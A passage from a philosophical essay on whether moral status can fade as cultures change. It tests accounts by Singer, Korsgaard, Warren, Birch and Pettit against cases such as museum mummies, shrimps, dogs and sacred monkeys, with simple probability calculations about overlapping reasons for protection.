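The museums' decisions don't show whether the earlier loss of respect for Nekht was a correction or a real loss. They reported no discovery about him, but they changed their view of how people should treat the dead. Whether Nekht had a claim all along depends on whether people can wrong someone who no longer exists, which philosophers dispute. Opinion polls won't settle that dispute. When National Museums Northern Ireland consulted the public about a mummified woman, Takabuti, 83% of visitors accepted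 the display of Egyptian remains if it was respectful, while 30% of respondents found such displays offensive and unnecessary. If the two figures describe the same group, some people must have agreed with both statements.

### When safeguards preserve mistakes

The rule against loss without change is compatible with the demand for room to correct mistakes, because the rule concerns moral status, and people correct mistakes by changing whom they recognise and protect. If Pan never existed, he had no moral status for the Greeks to take away when they stopped the sacrifices.

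In practice the two conflict, because people can safeguard an entity's status only by making it hard to withdraw recognition or protection. A law that is hard to repeal will protect Ellen, but a similar law would protect an idol at the expense of people who need the land. If the law is easy to repeal, people can quickly correct a mistake about the idol, but they can just as quickly remove Ellen's protection by claiming it was a mistake, as the doctors who ran the T4 programme could have claimed about their victims.

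One way to balance these risks is to compare the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that an entity has moral status, *W* the harm of wrongly withdrawing consideration, and *K* the cost of continuing it for nothing. Withdrawing it then does less expected harm than continuing only if:

*p* × *W* < (1 − *p*) × *K*

If *W* is nine times as large as *K*, people should withdraw consideration only when *p* is below 10%. This could serve as a rule for disputes, and it resembles Sebo's proposal about AI systems. But nobody has a common unit for measuring *W* and *K*, and the formula gives bad results when applied to gods. A believer can say that offending a god would be catastrophic. If *W* is large enough, people would have to continue the sacrifices even when *p* is tiny, so the most extravagant beliefs become the hardest to correct. Sebo avoids this by requiring a high enough chance of sentience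 before consideration is due. But the people who set that threshold might set it too high for a being they would rather not consider.

It is probably better to ask for different evidence in different cases. If an entity clearly has a welfare, correcting other beliefs about it, such as that it is divine, does not affect the claim that comes from its welfare. If it shows no sign of a welfare and giving it consideration places a heavy burden on somebody, its defenders should have to point to something that outsiders can check, as the judges required at Ayodhya. Where the evidence is unclear, people can prefer steps they can undo. The Hunterian can uncover the sarcophagus again if it reverses its decision, but a museum that had let researchers destroy the body could not restore it.

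This approach still depends on people's ability to recognise when a being has a welfare, and those who judge the evidence often stand to lose if they accept it. A farmer whose income depends on caged hens is badly placed to decide how much evidence of the hens' suffering is enough.

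## Existing accounts of moral status put to the test

The philosopher Peter Singer would say that the farmer's income makes no difference to how much his hens' suffering counts. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued that people should give equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, and that any being that can suffer has interests. His account is one of five kinds that might explain how moral status could last. The table compares them on the six conditions.

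| Account | Independence | No loss without change | Cover for the undefended | Rule for disputes | Room for correction | Working institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Singer) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can feel | No | Yes | No |
| An animal's own good (Korsgaard) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can feel | No | Yes | No |
| Several principles (Warren) | In part | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
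| History or commitment | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Hard | Sometimes |
| Precaution (Birch, Sebo) | Gives no ground | Gives no ground | Yes, if they might feel | Yes | Yes | In part |

The last column is weak throughout, because people have to build institutions and a theory can't do it for them.

### Sentience and the size of the crowd

Beings whose interests get equal weight can still be treated differently. A dog and a small child have no use for a vote, but both have an interest in not being kicked. On Singer's view, a kick will count for as much in 2300 as it does today. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can point out that humans chose sentience as the test, but hens suffer regardless of that choice.

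Singer's principle also covers Ellen, whether or not anyone visits her, but it gives her pain no more weight than equal pain in a pig. If a nurse had one dose of painkiller and a pig next door were in worse pain than Ellen, the principle would favour giving the dose to the pig.

People who accept Singer's account can still disagree about who is sentient. In 1975 Singer suggested drawing the line somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster. If it turned out that shrimps feel nothing, people could stop considering them without wronging any shrimp, so the account allows for correction. But until somebody finds out whether shrimps feel anything, a cook can't use the account to decide how to treat them.

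Singer is also a utilitarian, which makes his account less independent of human tastes than it first appears. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, for utilitarians an animal has moral status if its welfare counts in the calculation of what would be best overall. On other views, moral status gives people reasons that can conflict with that calculation, and at the highest level of moral status some considerations don't count at all, such as the pleasure someone might get from killing a person.

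For Singer, everyone's pleasure counts, including the spectators' at a dogfight. Suppose a fight makes the dogs suffer a thousand times as much as it pleases one spectator. If we weigh the total pleasure against the suffering, the fight is wrong with 900 spectators and may be right with 1,100. Singer could reply that the crowd would enjoy a football match nearly as much, so the fight adds little to their pleasure. That is probably true now, but it might not be in a culture that loved dogfights above all else. The dogs would have the same moral status in that culture, since their pain would count just as much, but what people are permitted to do to them would have changed.

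Delon mentions Nowheresville, a place the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined, where people have duties but nobody has a claim, so no one can wrong anybody. Under utilitarianism, a dog may be in the same position. People must count its pain, but if they leave it out, they seem to have miscalculated rather than wronged the dog. A utilitarian can avoid this by adding that people owe it to the dog to count its pain.

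On Singer's account, a forest matters morally only for the sake of the animals in it. In *Practical Ethics* he considers a dam that would flood a wooded valley. He says we can ask what drowning is like for a possum, but nothing corresponds to this for a tree whose roots are under water. And if a plant's flourishing did count, he doesn't see how anyone could weigh a two-thousand-year-old Huon pine against a tussock of grass. Most people would save the pine, but perhaps only because they are in awe of its age and size.

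Wetlesen (1999), in *The Moral Status of Beings who are not Persons*, tries to include plants by giving them a lower status. He starts from people, who clearly have moral status, and extends it to every other living thing according to how much it resembles a person. This puts the possum above the pine, but it doesn't help us choose between the pine and the tussock, since neither is much like a person.

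Wetlesen also assumes that moral norms get their binding force from some kind of recognition, so a duty to plants might stop binding anyone if nobody recognised it any more. He can reply that people who recognise their own moral status must treat similar cases similarly, but they would still have to agree that being alive is the similarity that matters.

### Korsgaard and the dogfight

Korsgaard can deny that the pleasures of the dogfight's 1,100 spectators add up to a large good that could outweigh the dogs' agony. On her view, an animal's good matters because it is good for that animal, and nothing is good without being good for someone. Each spectator has only his own small pleasure. But this view also makes it hard for her to explain why a rescuer should save five dogs instead of one.

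Korsgaard also has more to say to the people of 2300 than Singer does. They know that kicking hurts dogs, but they can reject Singer's principle that similar interests deserve equal weight. Korsgaard appeals to attitudes they presumably still have, since they want their own toothaches to stop and think others have reason not to cause them. If her argument works, they contradict themselves by dismissing the dog. The dog's claim would then depend on an attitude, but one that she thinks no rational being can give up.

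Korsgaard's account covers Ellen but doesn't rank her above a dog. She doubts that it makes sense to call one creature simply more important than another, because whatever is important is important *to* someone. Her account avoids having to explain Ellen's higher status only by giving up the ranking that raised the question.

She is in much the same position as Singer on shrimps and forests. A cook who doesn't know whether a shrimp feels anything also doesn't know whether it has a good of the relevant kind.

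### Warren's seven principles

Mary Anne Warren thought that no single property could explain everything people believe about moral status. In *Moral Status* (1997), she proposed seven principles, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. **Respect for life.** People should not harm a living thing without good reason.
2. **Anti-cruelty.** People should not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless an important aim leaves no other feasible way.
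3. **Agents' rights.** Moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
4. **Human rights.** Human beings who can feel but aren't moral agents have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities.
5. **Ecology.** Living things that matter to their ecosystem have a stronger status than they would otherwise, and people may give one to species and habitats as well.
6. **Mixed communities.** Animals that live in communities with people have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
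7. **Respect for others' attributions.** Moral agents should respect one another's views about what has moral status, as far as this is feasible and permissible.

The first three principles depend on what an entity is like, and the other four on its relations. The later principles mostly apply only within limits that the earlier ones set. Together they cover nearly everything in the seven cases. Ellen comes under the fourth, the last man's trees under the first, and the temple at Pathur under only the seventh.

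Warren's list also gives a believable account of how moral status can shrink without ending when a religion fades. The monkeys at Akpugoeze would lose whatever status they had under the seventh principle because of believers, but cruelty to them would be as wrong as before. The groves would keep the weak protection owed to living things, and perhaps more if they matter to the local ecosystem.

Only the sixth and seventh principles depend on what communities care about. Under these principles, if people stopped keeping dogs, dogs would fall to the status of wild animals with similar capacities, even though the dogs themselves had not changed, at least in the first generation.

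In 2001 the Taliban blew up two giant Buddhas carved into a cliff at Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in about the sixth century. The seventh principle explains why this was wrong even if statues have no welfare, since many people around the world revered them. But it would give no reason to spare the statues once nobody revered them. It is also a poor rule for disputes this deep, because the Taliban regarded the Buddhas as idols and would have said that respecting other people's reverence for them was not morally permissible.

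Warren defended equal rights by holding that moral status rises with an entity's relevant properties only up to a threshold, so that a genius ranks no higher than anyone else. One of her reasons was that few people could hope to live well without equal rights. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, objects that this reason conflicts with her own definition of moral status, which rules out reasons that rest only on benefits to people. He adds that a racist could use the same argument to give full status only to white people, on the ground that this would help white people flourish.

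Lovering considers a reply Warren could make, which is that practical reasons may never override principles that rest on what a being is like in itself. The racist's argument would then fail, because normal adults of every race are moral agents.

But Ellen is not a moral agent. Her own characteristics give her the same protection against cruelty that a dog has, and any further protection comes from the fourth principle. As Warren worded it, the principle is quite secure, because it requires only that Ellen be human and able to feel. It is less secure if the case for it rests on what other people gain. In a postscript to an earlier paper, Warren pointed out that permitting infanticide would deprive people who want to adopt a baby, but nobody is waiting to adopt Ellen.

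### What the past can secure

Kant thought that a dog's long service deserved a reward. If he was right, an owner who loses interest in the dog still owes it that reward, because the years of service have already happened. Accounts that ground moral status in history or commitment have this advantage over accounts that ground it in present affection. Similarly, a man who promises a dying friend that he will look after her parrot remains bound however much he comes to dislike the bird.

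The friend could have released him from his promise while she was alive. In Delon's example, someone promises to take you to a film, and you let him off so that he can finish a paper. A parrot can't release anyone from a duty, so if he also owes the care to the parrot because it has come to depend on him, that duty is harder to escape than most duties between adults.

But most beings have no such history with us. A stray dog has served nobody, and nobody has promised it anything. The same is true of an animal that biologists discover tomorrow, and of a baby whose parents left it at a hospital an hour ago. If history were the only ground of moral status, a person could kick the stray without wronging it. Even where there is a history, it binds mainly those who took part, as a parent's love does. The parrot's history therefore seems to explain an additional duty to it, not its moral status.

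Basing moral consideration on past events also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the past can't change. A family that promised to feed a household spirit did make the promise, whatever they later discover. They could say that a promise to nobody isn't a promise, but then what matters is whether the spirit exists, not the history.

In her doctoral thesis, *Ethical Implications of Reflective Equilibrium*, Simpson (2024) looks at a being's own past rather than other people's dealings with it. She argues that morally terrible acts lower a person's moral status and saintly ones raise it. In extreme cases, she thinks, a human being may rank below some animals. The theory applies only to beings responsible for their actions, so a dog does not lose status by biting. Her method is reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the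 two fit. In many of her cases, a rescuer can save only one of two beings from a burning building.

Simpson's cases may not show a difference in moral status. Someone might save a nurse before a murderer because the nurse deserves it more, or will do more good, without thinking that the murderer has a lower status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's status from how wrong it is to harm it, since special bonds can also affect how wrong an act is. Wetlesen separates the value a being has as an object of direct duties from the value an agent gains or loses by acting well or badly, and Simpson's intuitions could all be about the second kind of value.

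Her view technically satisfies the rule against loss without change, because committing a crime changes a person's history. In practice, it would endanger people who have no one to defend them. Cultures disagree about which acts are terrible, and people who wanted to mistreat prisoners could say that the prisoners had lowered their own status.

### Acting before anyone knows

None of these four accounts settles what the cook should do about the shrimps today. In 2017 Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, addressed this problem by proposing that animal protection laws cover a whole order of animals, such as the one that contains crabs and shrimps, once sound experiments have found a credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. In 2021 he led a review of more than 300 studies for the British government. The review recommended treating octopuses, crabs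 and their relatives as sentient, and Parliament then included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. He thinks people should then take proportionate precautions, and that panels of ordinary citizens should hear from experts and then decide which precautions are proportionate.

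Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long have suggested that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness is enough for some moral consideration. Sebo has compared two ways to decide how much. One is to treat a being that might be sentient as if it certainly were. The other is to multiply the chance that it is sentient by the weight its interests would have if it were. If a shrimp has a 20% chance of feeling pain, the second rule gives 100 shrimp the same weight as 20 that certainly feel it.

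Precaution doesn't give the shrimp moral status, which depends on whether it can feel. But caution is still partly for the shrimp's sake, whereas Carruthers worries that exceptions for people like Ellen would endanger others. Suppose a cook boils a shrimp alive without caring whether it feels anything, and in fact it doesn't. He hasn't wronged the shrimp, but he has been reckless, like a driver who shuts his eyes at a crossing that happens to be empty.

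Changes in culture can still affect what precaution requires in practice. A citizens' panel in 2300 might accept that shrimps probably feel pain but decide that preventing it isn't worth half a minute of a cook's time. Birch asks panels to be consistent, which would help the shrimps only if people treated other animals better. Precaution is also limited under the British law, which set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have considered how their policies affect animals. Ministers have to reply, but they don't have to change the policy.

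### A dog whose owner is in a good mood

Suppose a man treats his dog, Tess, kindly because he is cheerful, and he has been cheerful for ten years. A woman treats her dog, Bruno, kindly because she knows neglect would hurt him. Both dogs have had the same food, walks and company, but Tess's owner would have kicked her if he had woken up in a foul mood.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a theory about what Tess lacks. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that some goods require more than good treatment. A friend has to favour you and be someone who would still favour you if it became inconvenient. Pettit calls the favour a thin benefit. Friendship, the rich good, consists in providing that benefit robustly, across a range of situations that may never arise. Likewise, honesty consists in robustly telling the truth, and respect in robustly leaving people alone.

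Pettit, in *Restating the claims*, sets limits to the range. A person must provide the benefit wherever the other still needs it, no weightier consideration gets in the way, and nothing has taken away the ability to provide it. Applied to a dog, this gives a fairly exact test:

*An owner's kindness is robust if and only if she would care for the dog in every situation where it needed care, nothing more important prevented her and she was able to, whatever her mood.*

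Bruno's owner passes the test even if she would leave him in a burning house to save a child, but Tess's owner fails it even though he has never kicked her.

Pettit distinguishes this kind of security from a high probability of good treatment. People rightly want better odds against natural dangers, which is why they get vaccinated. They also want protection against another person's will, even when that person is unlikely to harm them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Tess's owner will ever be in a foul mood, and a 5% chance that Bruno's owner will have a stroke and be unable to feed him. Tess is then more likely than Bruno to be treated well all her life, but only Bruno has robust kindness.

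Tess doesn't know that she depends on a mood, so one may ask why this should matter to her. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane thinks most animals have no interest in freedom beyond their interest in avoiding pain and death. If he is right, Tess may simply be better off than Bruno. The philosopher Eze Paez disagrees. According to GREEA's *New publication*, a notice of one of his papers, he argues that most animals live under human mastery and that freedom from it can benefit beings without free will.

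Pettit links respect to agents who can make autonomous choices, which probably excludes Tess. He links virtues such as kindness to the broader need of beings who can't supply everything for themselves and so rely on others. He is writing about people, but a dog relies on others at least as much.

One of the objections the philosopher Hurley raises in *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of Pettit's book, bears on Tess. Hurley imagines a stranger who has been conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour someone in all circumstances. The stranger would be more dependable than that person's friends but still wouldn't be a friend. Friendship must therefore involve more than robustness, though robustness may be most of what matters for an animal like Tess, who mainly needs someone to feed her and not kick her.

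Hurley also points out that Pettit explains why we should want other people to have robust dispositions better than he explains why we should develop them ourselves. This may not matter much between people, because each can press the others to develop them, but Tess can't press her owner. He needs some other reason to become robustly kind, and the obvious one is that she can suffer. So Pettit's idea describes the protection an animal should get if it has a ground of moral status, but doesn't supply that ground.

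A law against cruelty would make Tess less dependent on her owner's mood, especially if an inspector could take her away from him. But she would then depend on the inspector, and on legislators who could repeal the law. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* argues that giving animals rights likewise leaves them under human domination, because those who receive a status must be able to challenge it, and animals can't. Guardians could challenge it for them, as the temple's representative did for Pathur. Pettit accepts that security comes in degrees, and Tess is safer if three people would have to turn against her than if one would.

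### Several reasons at once

A similar thought leads conservationists to offer several reasons for protecting the same thing. The monkeys at Boabeng-Fiema have the taboo, the wildlife laws and the money that tourists bring. Suppose that over the next fifty years people have a 30% chance of abandoning each of these reasons, and that the three are independent of one another. The chance that people abandon all of them is

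0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

With one reason the monkeys would have a 30% chance of losing everything that protects them, so the improvement is large.

It depends heavily on independence, though. A civil war could keep tourists away, stop the wildlife officers from working and scatter the people who keep the taboo. Let *c* be the chance of an event that would end all three reasons at once. To keep the comparison fair, suppose each reason still has a 30% chance of failing overall. Then, if no such event happens, each fails independently with probability *q*, where

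*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q* = 0.3,

and the chance that all three fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³.

If *c* is 10%, for example, *q* is about 22%, and the chance of losing all three comes to 11%.

| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all three reasons fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

So a 10% chance of a shared cause makes it about four times as likely that all three reasons fail, even though no single reason has become weaker. Adding more reasons of the same kind then hardly helps. If the reasons were independent, a fourth would reduce the chance that they all fail from 2.7% to 0.8%. With a 10% chance of an event that would end all four, it would reduce that chance only from 11.0% to 10.2%, and no number of further such reasons could bring it below 10%.

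The reasons may also affect one another. Visitors probably come to Boabeng-Fiema partly because the taboo has left the monkeys unafraid of people, so if the taboo goes, tourists could eventually stop coming. If Tribe is right that arguing from benefits erodes the sense of obligation, a new reason can also weaken an old one. But the failure of one reason can lead people to create another, as when the traditional authorities asked for a sanctuary because the Saviour Church ignored the taboo. Where people respond like that, the chance of losing every reason could be lower than 2.7%.

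Someone who wants to protect the monkeys should therefore look for reasons that don't depend on the same thing. A tourist lodge and a souvenir market both need visitors, so they are almost one reason. A lodge and a legal settlement that a court can enforce are much less likely to fail together.

All these figures are chances that people will stop recognising or protecting the monkeys, not that the monkeys will lose their moral status. If the capacity to suffer is enough to give a monkey moral status, the monkey will still have it in the 2.7% of cases where every human reason has gone. If a monkey has no moral status of its own, human reasons for being kind to it won't give it any, however many there are.

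Having several reasons does bear on moral status in one way, by affecting how confident we can be that something has it. Someone who doesn't know which theory is right can be more confident that a monkey has moral status than that a tree does, because Singer, Korsgaard, Warren and Wetlesen all include monkeys, but only Warren and Wetlesen include trees. Her confidence should change if she meets a better argument, but not because people have lost interest in monkeys.
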